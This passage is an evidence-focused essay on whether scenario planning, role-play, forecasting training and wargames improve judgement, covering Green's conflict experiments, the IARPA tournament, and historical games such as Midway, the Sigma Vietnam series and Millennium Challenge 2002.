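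The researchers welcomed the move towards intuition as a sign of more creative thinking. This is hard to accept because people who score high on the questionnaire's rational style say they double-check their sources and decide in a logical and systematic way. Readers of vivid stories need those habits more than usual, given what Tversky and Kahneman found. The questionnaire is also meant to measure long-standing habits, which a few workshops seem unlikely to have changed so much. Participants may have learned to describe themselves in the language of the workshops, and Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people saw themselves, not how well they decided. The comparison group were volunteers rather than people chosen at random, and they started with a much lower rational score of 2.97.

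Company accounts are a more objective measure. A 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profitability. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use scenario planning in the first place. Good management might also explain both the higher profits and the use of scenarios. A better study would compare firms that had similar results before some of them adopted the method, or randomly choose which divisions of a large company use it first.

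### Why organisations leave scenarios unused

Scenarios can improve decisions only if decision-makers use them. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Schoemaker co-wrote, describes several cases its authors know first-hand. Shell's first scenarios, from around 1970, included one that anticipated the tripling of oil prices in 1973. According to the article, the company ignored them because a small group of planners in London had written them without involving enough of its top leaders. Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had far more influence, because senior leaders took part and the company redesigned its planning around them.

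At an American transport company, senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric lorries but hesitated to present their scenarios to its top executives. One engineer explained that they were used to arguing from evidence and that the scenarios might look like fiction. At a city water utility, planners wrote scenarios and handed them to operational managers, most of whom did not know what to do with them. When somebody proposed a new exercise ten years later, few people were interested.

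The article recommends connecting scenarios to the rest of an organisation's work, for example through flexible plans and indicators that staff check regularly. Its best example is a chemical company it calls Alchemy, which tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were moving ahead, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. Alchemy clearly used its scenarios, but this doesn't show that it chose the right projects. All these cases come from people who study and promote scenario planning, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often things go wrong.

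The engineer's worry also deserves more sympathy than it gets in the article. An executive who refuses to act on a story without evidence may be resisting change, but may also be avoiding the mistake Tetlock's experts made.

### When a changed judgement is a better one

Phadnis and colleagues argue that nobody can judge scenario planning by the outcomes of decisions, because too many other things affect those outcomes. They are right about a single port. But in a trial that covered enough decisions and randomly assigned planners to work with or without scenarios, luck would largely even out. Such a trial would take decades for infrastructure, so researchers measure changes in judgement instead. That measure can miss a lot, as the following invented example shows.

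A port authority can build a whole terminal now for $100 million. Alternatively, it can build half for $60 million and add the other half for another $60 million if trade grows. A full terminal is worth $150 million if trade grows. If trade stays flat, either version is worth $40 million. The gains and losses, in millions of dollars, are:

| Plan | Trade grows | Trade stays flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
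| Build it all now | +50 | −60 |
| Build in stages | +30 | −20 |

If p is the chance that trade grows, the expected value is 50p − 60(1 − p) for building everything now and 30p − 20(1 − p) for building in stages. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, and building everything now has the higher expected value when p is above that.

Before a scenario workshop, the port's planners think growth is 80% likely, so they want to build everything now. The workshop presents two worlds with growth and two without, and treats all four as equally plausible. The planners now think growth is about 50% likely and decide to build in stages. If the true chance is 50%, the workshop has improved the expected result from a loss of $5 million to a gain of $5 million. If it is 80%, as the planners first thought, the workshop has reduced the expected gain from $28 million to $20 million. A questionnaire would record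 the same move towards flexibility in both cases, so it couldn't show whether the workshop had improved the decision.

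## Experiments on whether role-play and scenario training improve forecasts

Researchers can test whether a method improves judgement by comparing forecasts with real outcomes. In such experiments, students who acted out a conflict predicted the real decision about twice as often as game theorists did, and a 45-minute course in scenario thinking slightly improved forecasts of world events.

### Acting out real conflicts

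In simulated interaction, people act out the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) gave each player one role and told them to stay in it. The players then read an account of the conflict, put on name badges and met the other parties. They held meetings and private talks until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. They then ticked the option on a printed list that matched their decision.

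Most players were university students with no special knowledge of the dispute. For comparison, other students read about the conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, brings together the results for eight real conflicts. He disguised most of them so that participants would not recognise them. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision:

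| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American footballers' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
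| Employee's grievance over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages weight each conflict equally and cover 354 forecasts by unaided students, 101 by game theorists and 105 from simulated interaction. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally likely to do better on each conflict, this would happen once in 256 tries. When Green and a colleague asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess each method's accuracy, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for simulated interaction (40%).

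The water dispute began when Syria dammed the Euphrates and started filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow to Iraq. Iraq depended almost completely on the river and threatened to bomb the dam. In 1975, with both armies massing on the border, Saudi Arabia called the two governments together. Iraq could declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria could release more water, which it did. Nine of the ten student groups reached the same decision, while six of the eight game theorists and about half of the unaided students predicted it.

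This was the easiest conflict for the game theorists, and nine out of ten is hard to distinguish from six out of eight. The supermarket case is more impressive. A manufacturer proposed a new way of selling its appliances, and the supermarket company committed to it for the long term. Simulated interaction predicted this 75% of the time, but most game theorists expected only a short trial.

Some outcomes were hard to score. Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option on the lists would have been as a forecast. Most thought that no option fully matched what Iraq and Syria did. One objected that the option Green counted as correct implied that Syria would release enough water, which was not part of the real decision. Simulated interaction still scored higher on this measure, averaging 6.6 against 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for random choices.

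Several groups can also play the same conflict separately, with their most common decision taken as the forecast. This forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands. Only four of the 14 groups reached that decision, although nine others came close. This method works only if groups reach the right decision more often than any other, so adding more groups would probably not have helped here.

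A role-play can predict accurately without improving decisions if the decision-makers don't believe the result. One possible example is Green's account of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played the managers of competing generators. The behaviour in the role-play conflicted with the executives' own ideas about how the market should work, so they ignored it. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future", as the company found out to its detriment.

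### Doubts about the 62%

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, who reviewed the first study favourably, was not a neutral judge. He had worked on role-playing as a forecasting method for years, and three of the eight conflicts came from his research. He had also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns.

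Some reviewers thought the study had too few participants. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied that a forecasting study needs only five to 20 experts, because they are predicting other people's behaviour rather than their own. He also dropped the conflicts one at a time to see whether one case explained the result, and the role-play forecasts still had 42% to 54% fewer errors than the game theorists' forecasts. He doubted that participants had played along with the researchers' expectations, because earlier research had found little sign that people do this. But he thought other biases were possible, and suggested that someone who saw advantages in game theory repeat the experiment.

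One conflict is missing from the table. In the Panalba case, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers. Game theorists predicted the decision 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Armstrong left the case out because the opposing parties never met, and Green followed him. The reason is sensible, since the method depends on interaction, but the exclusion removed the only case in which game theorists were more accurate. Including it raises the game theorists' average from 31% to 37% and the role-players' from 62% to 63%, which doesn't change the main result.

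The experiments also tested game theorists more than game theory. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and the 21 who returned forecasts spent a little under 40 minutes on each conflict. Economics students rated their explanations for signs of applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. A formal model might have done better, though the game theorists were free to build one.

Other commentators, including Erev, Roth and colleagues, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that the critics' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: the water dispute, the takeover and the pay grievance. The game theorists were 39% accurate on these, up from 26% on the earlier five. Simulated interaction was 63% accurate,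 about the same as before.

Hindsight is a more serious worry, because researchers drew up the list of options for six of the eight conflicts after they knew the outcome. On the other two, the footballers' and nurses' disputes, simulated interaction averaged 71%, against about 40% for the game theorists. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that hindsight produced the advantage.

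Armstrong also describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the parties would cancel their contract, which they did, while role-playing gave 42%. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, the two forecasts score 1.55 and 0.67. Role-playing was much more accurate, but still did worse than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.50.

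In 2005 Green found no comparisons of this kind except his own and Armstrong's. A later study added a ninth conflict, and the average for simulated interaction was 60%. The result has held up on new cases, but researchers who favoured the method ran all of these tests.

### Why imagining the other side is not enough

Thinking through the roles in a conflict takes less effort than acting them out, but it did not make forecasts more accurate when Green tested it in *Role Thinking* with 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students, using nine conflicts. This suggests that the advantage of role-playing comes from the interaction, because role-players can make an offer and see how the other side reacts instead of having to guess.

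Expertise did not make up the difference either. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts improved when they used structured analogies, which means listing similar past conflicts and forecasting from how those ended. Their accuracy was then 45%, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. The method is useful for anyone who can't recruit people for a role-play, though advanced AI has few close precedents.

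Armstrong (2001) advises in *Role Playing* that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's results suggest that a rough match may be enough. In the steel company case, Green gave the leading roles in eight groups to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of these groups were right, as were five of the other nine.

### From a pay dispute to an AI race

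*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) cites this research in support of role-playing games about AI, but acknowledges that a role-play may produce no new insights, or irrelevant ones. One of its main claims is that role-plays bring up "black swans", which are unprecedented, improbable events with a high impact. Green's experiments don't support that claim, because they measured how often players chose the right option from a list, and a surprise missing from the list could not count as a success.

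The story of Alder and Birch has one decision much like those in the experiments. In March, Birch learns that Alder's progress has tripled. It can cut its safety tests, keep them, hire away Alder's staff or ask for regulation. Ten groups could each play Birch's board, its safety team, its investors and a regulator, and an analyst could count how many groups chose each option. If most groups kept the tests, the story's author would have good reason to lower the 80% chance that Birch cuts them.

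The other four steps, such as the missed flaw, are mostly technical, and role-play can't test them. At 80% each, those four steps have a combined probability of 41%, so even perfect knowledge of Birch's decision would leave the probability of the whole story between 0% and 41%. Also, students can draw on everyday experience to play a nurse or a manager, but nobody has experience of being an advanced AI system.

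Green's players usually had to reach one decision, while an AI scenario may contain a decision every few months for years. Suppose simulated interaction correctly predicts each of five successive decisions 62% of the time, if it got the earlier ones right. It would predict the whole sequence only 9% of the time. At 31% per decision, the figure would be 0.3%. Role-play could therefore be much more accurate than the alternatives and still usually get the full story wrong. It seems best suited to single decisions with a few identifiable parties, where the main uncertainty is how people will respond to one another.

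### Forty-five minutes of scenario training

A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested whether scenarios help people to predict a wider range of events. Five university groups competed. One group, led by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, ran a randomised experiment that began its first year with 1,593 people (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Participants gave probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update them until the question closed. The first year's scores cover 85 questions.

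The researchers randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of others' forecasts, or to work in a team.

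Scenario training beat no training (t(1056) = 3.25, p < .001), and probability training beat scenario training (t(1053) = 2.23, p = .026). Both effects were small, at roughly 0.2 and 0.14 standard deviations, but with more than a thousand people in each comparison, even small effects can be statistically significant.

The Brier scores show when the training helped. The following figures, on the scale from 0 to 2, are simple averages across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

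| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mainly in the first week. On a yes-or-no question, an improvement from 0.43 to 0.39 is like giving the correct answer a 56% chance instead of 54%. Halfway through a question's forecasting period, the benefit had almost disappeared, perhaps because thinking of more possibilities is most useful when little news has arrived. Probability training kept most of its advantage to the end. By the last week, working in a team helped more than either course, with untrained team members scoring 0.22 compared with 0.31 for untrained people working alone.

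This is good evidence for the course as a whole, but not for storytelling in particular. The scenario module also warned people against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. Tetlock's experts had made that last mistake after imagining Canada's future. The warnings alone might have produced the whole gain. The untrained group took no alternative course, so some of the benefit could also have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about forecasting. A cleaner trial would have one group write scenarios, one learn only the rules for coherent probabilities, one do both, and one spend the time on something unrelated.

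Mellers and colleagues kept probability training for the second year but dropped scenario training, so the evidence for scenario training comes from a single year. Probability training again beat no training (F(1, 882) = 19.12, p < .001).

Average scores can hide poor results on individual questions, such as whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with how often such events happen, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise doesn't make 20% a bad forecast, but a tournament with 85 questions provides little evidence on whether training helps people judge much rarer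 events, such as an AI catastrophe.

### Turning a wargame into an experiment

A single wargame can't show why its players acted as they did. If Birch's players cut their safety tests after hearing that Alder's progress has tripled, the news might have persuaded them, or they might have done it anyway. To find out, an organiser can run many games that differ only in whether players hear the news, and toss a coin to decide which groups hear it. The other groups form the control condition and get the same briefing without the news. If the groups that hear the news cut their tests more often than the control groups, and the difference is too large for chance to explain, the news probably caused it.

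The number of games needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of the control groups cut their tests. The organiser needs about 42 games in each condition, or 84 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 50% takes about 390 games in each condition, or 780 in total, which is almost 4,000 people at five players a game. Intelligence Rising, the AI race exercise, had been played 43 times by 2024, but not as a randomised trial.

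Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used this approach to study whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. Their 580 players formed cabinets of four to six people, each governing a fictional country called Our State during a crisis with a nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State. An intelligence handout told some groups that Other State might be able to hack their nuclear command system, some that they could hack Other State's, some both, and some neither. Facilitators read from a script and could not add to it.

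Schneider and colleagues found that uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use weapons first, contrary to one theory that leaders who fear losing control of their weapons will do so. They call the game "quasi-experimental", and its size limits how much can be concluded from finding no effect. At about five players a group, 580 players make roughly 116 groups, or 29 in each of the four conditions. If about half the groups in one condition took some action, the share in another would have to differ by about 26 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Pooling the conditions reduces the difference needed, but a modest effect could still go unnoticed.

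The same caution applies to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a randomised trial from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) varied who played, comparing experts with language models.

Schneider's team gave players one move in each of two separate scenarios, and what a cabinet did in the first had no effect on the second. This made the groups easy to compare and removed the need for an adjudicator, whose rulings could have differed from one game to the next. But players never faced the consequences of their threats, so the game can't show how a crisis grows over several rounds. A long game with real officials, an inventive opponent and an adjudicator may gain some *external validity* (confidence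 that the result would hold in the real world) but lose some *internal validity* (confidence that the changed factor caused the result).

Online play makes large samples cheaper to collect, but it changes how the game is run and who plays it. In *Experiences with SIGNAL*, Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) describe a three-player nuclear crisis game they built with colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere. Software with fixed rules replaced the adjudicators, and players negotiated by text chat. The game attracted thousands of people, but often too few were online at once to start a match, so staff took turns on "play duty". About a third of the players were unpaid members of the public, who may not behave as a president would.

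Results from a game can differ from those of a simpler experiment. Researchers studied nuclear weapons tailored for limited use with the wargame SIGNAL and with a survey that described similar situations. Having such weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. The survey gave researchers tighter control, while players in the game faced opponents who could retaliate. Analysts can't infer from either result what a real government would do.

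Testing how well wargames forecast requires real cases, as in Green's work, but wargamers have no agreed set of them. *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames* (2023), a review of the published research, found few papers and no common method for measuring how well wargames work. Disguised conflicts with known outcomes could fill part of the gap. Organisers could randomly assign groups to play each conflict as a matrix game, a game with a free umpire, or a plain simulated interaction, and count how often each version reaches the decision the real parties made.

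## Past wargames and scenarios compared with what happened

Wargamers can rarely cite experiments, so they tend to defend their method with historical examples. American naval officers played out a war with Japan long before 1941, Pentagon officials played out a losing war in Vietnam, and Shell's planners described an oil crisis a year before it came. Some of these stories are more accurate than others, but even an accurate one can't show how often games and scenarios are right.

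### Why a list of successes gives no accuracy rate

Suppose a historian searches an archive of 200 old wargames, each about a different possible event, and finds 12 in which the players warned of an event that happened within five years. To judge the games, the historian also has to count the events that players failed to warn of, the warnings that came to nothing, and the games that rightly raised no alarm. Here are invented figures for two archives:

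| | First archive | Second archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits (warning, event happened) | 12 | 12 |
| Misses (no warning, event happened) | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms (warning, nothing happened) | 48 | 108 |
| Correct silences (no warning, nothing happened) | 132 | 72 |

In each archive, players warned of 12 of the 20 events that happened, or 60%, so the hits alone don't distinguish the archives. In the first, players gave warnings in only 27% of the cases where nothing happened, so their warnings were informative. An event followed 20% of the warnings and 6% of the cases without a warning. In the second, players gave warnings 60% of the time whether or not anything happened. Events followed 10% of those warnings, the same as the rate across all cases.

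The share of correct answers can mislead too. Players in the first archive were right in 144 of 200 games, or 72%. Someone who never warned of anything would have been right 90% of the time, but would have missed every event that did happen.

No table comparing real wargames with later events seems to exist, and it would be hard to compile. John Curry, who runs the History of Wargaming Project, found that most of the larger Cold War games are still secret, lost or otherwise unavailable. Many games also set no date by which the events they depict should happen. Participants in Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise, faced a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. No such attack has followed, but nobody can say when the exercise should count as a false alarm. And if officials prevent the harm by acting on a good warning, the warning will look like a false alarm.

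Some games will also resemble later events by chance. If each of 100 games has a 3% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

### The US Navy's games before the Pacific war

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war with Japan in wargames. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet, later told students there that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". An essay from the Hoover Institution dates the remark to a 1960 lecture and gives an archive reference. Other writers date it to 1950 and add that Nimitz made an exception for kamikaze attacks.

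Even with that exception, the remark is too generous. According to Curry, the American navy did not realise until 1943 that Japan had a torpedo with about the range of a cruiser's guns, and at first it blamed submarines for the hits. The game designers failed to foresee this weapon and could not write rules for it, because naval intelligence had missed it.

The U.S. Navy notes that its own carriers had "attacked" Pearl Harbor by surprise in at least four major exercises during the 1920s and 1930s. The admirals in charge knew that the base was vulnerable and had a plan for air defence, which Nimitz later kept unchanged. They had foreseen the kind of attack, but could not have learned from an exercise that it would come on 7 December 1941.

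The games' clearest success concerned how to relieve the Philippines. Many officers wanted to sail there straight from Hawaii. Rubel recounts that the games repeatedly showed the fleet would first need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands, but supporters of the direct route prevailed until the mid-1930s. The navy eventually accepted the finding and fought its way through the islands during the war. Nobody can know whether the direct route would have failed as badly as it did in the games, because the navy never tried it.

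The Hoover essay calls it a myth that the college won the navy its victory simply by doing its job well. According to the essay, the navy's leaders often dismissed the games, which mainly influenced the students. The students learned to question plans and to think about aircraft and submarines, and some later commanded fleets. This is plausible, but there is no comparison group of similar American admirals who had never played, and the Japanese navy also played wargames and lost.

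### The carriers that came back before Midway

From 1 to 4 May 1942, Japanese commanders rehearsed their attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*, with Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki presiding. In the usual account of the game, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and ruled nine hits, which sank *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* still sank but reappeared in a later game. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both.

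The evidence for this is thin. The story comes from a 1951 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, an airman who attended the game and whose accounts of other wartime events contain proven errors. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) notes that no records of the game survive and counts Fuchida as the only eyewitness. But *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a hobbyist's study of the sources, quotes a passage from the book that names Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya, as the umpire who rolled the dice. The two witnesses wrote the same book, and they may have wanted to blame Ugaki for a defeat they had helped to plan.

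If the story is true, Ugaki had a good reason to intervene. The bombers in the game attacked from high altitude. In the real battle, high-altitude bombers dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and missed every time, and dive bombers sank the ships. The dice result therefore matched the sinkings but not their cause, so it counts as a correct prediction only if the scoring ignores how the carriers sank.

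The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, an official American history, gives a stronger version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it impossible. The hobbyist traces a similar story to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, who told it second-hand and named no source.

Rubel defends the umpires over the dice but criticises the planners. Somebody at the game asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question, because their plan depended on surprise, and they did not even send out more search aircraft. Rubel's source is also Fuchida's book, so this is not independent confirmation. The hobbyist replies that the fleet did have orders to keep half of its torpedo bombers armed against ships. In a second game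 on 25 May, Japan lost one carrier and had two damaged, and there is no sign that anyone overruled the result. The planners seem to have heard the warning but done too little about it.

### Vietnam in the Pentagon's basement

The Pentagon ran ten games about Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967 under the name Sigma. It held two in 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes the first of these two as a four-day game in April with free adjudication, two moves and three teams of about 15 players. The American team escalated, and the North Vietnamese team responded by sending more troops south.

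Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that the games in the series kept ending the same way even when the players, rules and scenario changed. In the games, bombing did not make North Vietnam give up, and the United States got stuck in a long and costly war. This central result matched what happened in the actual war.

At a panel published as the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), Ganz called the accuracy of the Vietnam wargames "almost clairvoyant". In one game, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and the real landing came on 8 March. But in the first 1964 game, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York that July and charmed delegates in fluent English. This didn't happen, and nobody counts it as a miss. Some matches also needed little foresight, because the players were testing options that their own colleagues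 were planning.

The first game is also credited with predicting a war of several years and more than 500,000 American troops. Players can hardly work through years of fighting in two moves, so much of that forecast probably came from the adjudicators or the closing discussion. Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, recalls that he and another CIA officer who had played told the agency's director, John McCone, at the time that the game seriously underestimated opposition from the public and Congress. The panel's introduction, however, credits the series with predicting massive protests.

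Officials also probably didn't need a game to reach the main conclusion. By 1 March 1964, a group of 12 officials led by Robert Johnson of the State Department had studied the bombing plan and concluded that it would not work. According to Ford, CIA analysts had been saying much the same since at least 1961. Some of the people who played North Vietnam had commissioned or heard about RAND Corporation research on how determined the Viet Cong were. The game's result may have reflected what specialists already believed, in which case it was correct but added little.

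The historian Mark Moyar objected on the panel that the games mostly tested gradual pressure. They therefore provide little evidence about the heavy, immediate bombing that the military chiefs wanted. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, complained that the games gave air power too little weight. His complaint was self-interested, but it was hard to refute because umpires decided the outcomes by judgment rather than by fixed rules.

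Vietnam is the best-documented case here of a warning that officials received and rejected. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes the historian H.R. McMaster, who wrote that National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy found the conclusion "too harsh". Under Secretary of State George Ball asked why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown them to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached President Johnson, but *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them.

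Schneider and Ganz also write that the games lowered McCone's confidence in bombing. Ford's account doesn't fit this claim well, at least for the first game. In May 1964, a month after that game, McCone urged that if the United States attacked North Vietnam, it should "go in hard".

Officials rejected the warning partly because they saw no alternative. Robert Johnson admitted that his group could not suggest another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory, and policymakers thought a negotiated settlement would soon lead to one. A game that shows a plan failing improves a decision only if there is a better option that decision-makers are willing to consider, even if that option is giving up.

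### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge has become the standard example of a rigged wargame. US Joint Forces Command ran it in 2002 to test new ideas for fast, networked warfare. More than 13,500 troops took part from 25 locations, according to the official account in the Hoover Institution's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) reported from leaks that the setting was apparently Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy and sank more than a dozen simulated American warships in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers then restored the fleet and continued the game.

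Restarting the exercise was reasonable. Naval Gazing (2018), a hobbyist's blog, argues that it makes sense to learn from an early disaster, reset and continue, because a large exercise is not held to see who wins. According to *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), the command also replied that a real fleet would probably not have been so close to shore.

The organisers' next decisions are harder to defend. They ordered Van Riper's side to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and not to shoot at approaching transport aircraft, according to the encyclopaedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*. Van Riper objected in a memo dated 12 August, now available as the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He was hardly neutral, and he called his own evaluations subjective.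 But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command admitted in its own review to constraining the enemy so that the American side would win.

The later American victory is therefore very weak evidence that the new ideas worked. The sinking of the fleet suggested a weakness worth investigating, but it happened only once and under disputed conditions. Critics writing in War on the Rocks blame the design, which combined a seminar game, an experiment and a live exercise, leaving too many variables to analyse any of them properly.

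People still draw opposite lessons from the event. Bradford and Gellert, two professors at the US Army War College, praise it as a good example of enemy free play, while Van Riper's memo has the heading "Limits to Red Free Play". Play was free in the opening attack, as the professors describe, and limited afterward, as Van Riper describes.

### A pandemic exercise months before COVID-19

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies, 12 states and many local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and it was expected to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000. The department's draft report in October described problems that all recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020: confusion over which agency was in charge, states that did not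 know how to request supplies, and shortages of protective equipment and ventilators that American factories could not quickly make up.

The exercise's designers assumed a pandemic rather than predicting one, and nothing the participants did could have made it more or less likely. The designers also chose influenza, whereas COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. But the findings about supplies and authority didn't depend on those details, so the exercise was useful for making decisions even though it had no predictive value.

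The draft report came out about three months before the first confirmed American case. The government could have settled who was in charge in that time, but it could hardly have built a domestic mask industry. Some of the weaknesses were not new, so it may be fairer to criticize officials for failing to fix them in the years before the exercise than for ignoring its warning.

### Games about Ukraine, and when to score them

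Curry's study of past games, written around 2019, includes a 2003 commercial board game about Ukraine. Its designer, Joseph Miranda, assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately commit a force of equal size. Curry judged the assumed scale "completely wrong" because the fighting that began in 2014 mostly involved small units. In February 2022, Russia invaded with at least 150,000 troops, and NATO still sent no army. Miranda was wrong about NATO, but whether he seemed right about Russia depended on whether the game was judged before or after the 2022 invasion.

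Players in a game at Marine Corps University fought out a Russian invasion of Ukraine shortly before the real one. James Lacey and colleagues published an account on 2 March 2022, six days after the invasion began, and described how closely the game resembled the war's opening. The players did not know what would happen, which makes this better evidence than a game reconstructed from memory. But the account appeared only after the resemblance was visible, and readers can't know whether a game that had gone differently would have been published. Organisers could easily solve this by depositing sealed, dated results before the event.

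### Wrong numbers in useful games

Curry's main evidence is a comparison of rulebooks from declassified tactical games, published between 1976 and 1984, that seemed to represent the same weapons in the same situations. The probabilities for tank combat ranged from 6% to 96%, and those for an anti-tank missile from 26% to 83%. Curry did not compare these figures with real combat, but whatever the true figure for tanks was, at least one of the two extreme rulebooks' figures was off by 45 percentage points or more.

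The larger games may have had a worse flaw in overlooking supply. Before 1973 a Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles, compared with 1,500 in 1980. Curry calculates that an invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days, and he found no sign that the professional games of the time accounted for this. He got the idea from a hobby game that makes players move their own supply lorries. His calculation is also untested, because the invasion never happened.

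Curry still concludes that professional games are invaluable because they train people to make decisions under pressure and help them see a conflict from the other side. An officer can practise making decisions even with the wrong hit rates, just as a pilot can practise emergency drills in an imperfect simulator. But Curry's evidence for these benefits is weaker than his evidence for the errors. He showed the errors by comparing documents, while for the benefits he relies mostly on handbooks and books by people who run or promote wargames. He also left open what players learned from the wrong numbers. An officer whose missiles hit 83% of the time in the classroom might learn tactics that would be disastrous if only 26% hit.

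Playing the game once with each figure would show whether the players' plans depend on the number. Errors that change plans can be expensive. NATO governments that overlooked the Soviet army's shortage of lorries may have prepared for a stronger attack than it could have sustained.

In *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, Rohrer suggests replaying historical battles many times and comparing the results with what happened. A good match would not prove every rule correct, since two mistakes can cancel out. The test would be much stronger if the designers had not used the same battles to write the rules.

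### Shell and the oil crisis of 1973

Scenario planners have one famous success of their own, which Pierre Wack described in two articles for *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. His team at Shell looked at the oil market from the producing governments' side. Demand was rising fast, but some of these governments already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output. In 1972 the team told Shell's managers to expect a disruption and a sharp rise in prices within a few years. It said supply could keep up smoothly only if three miracles happened.

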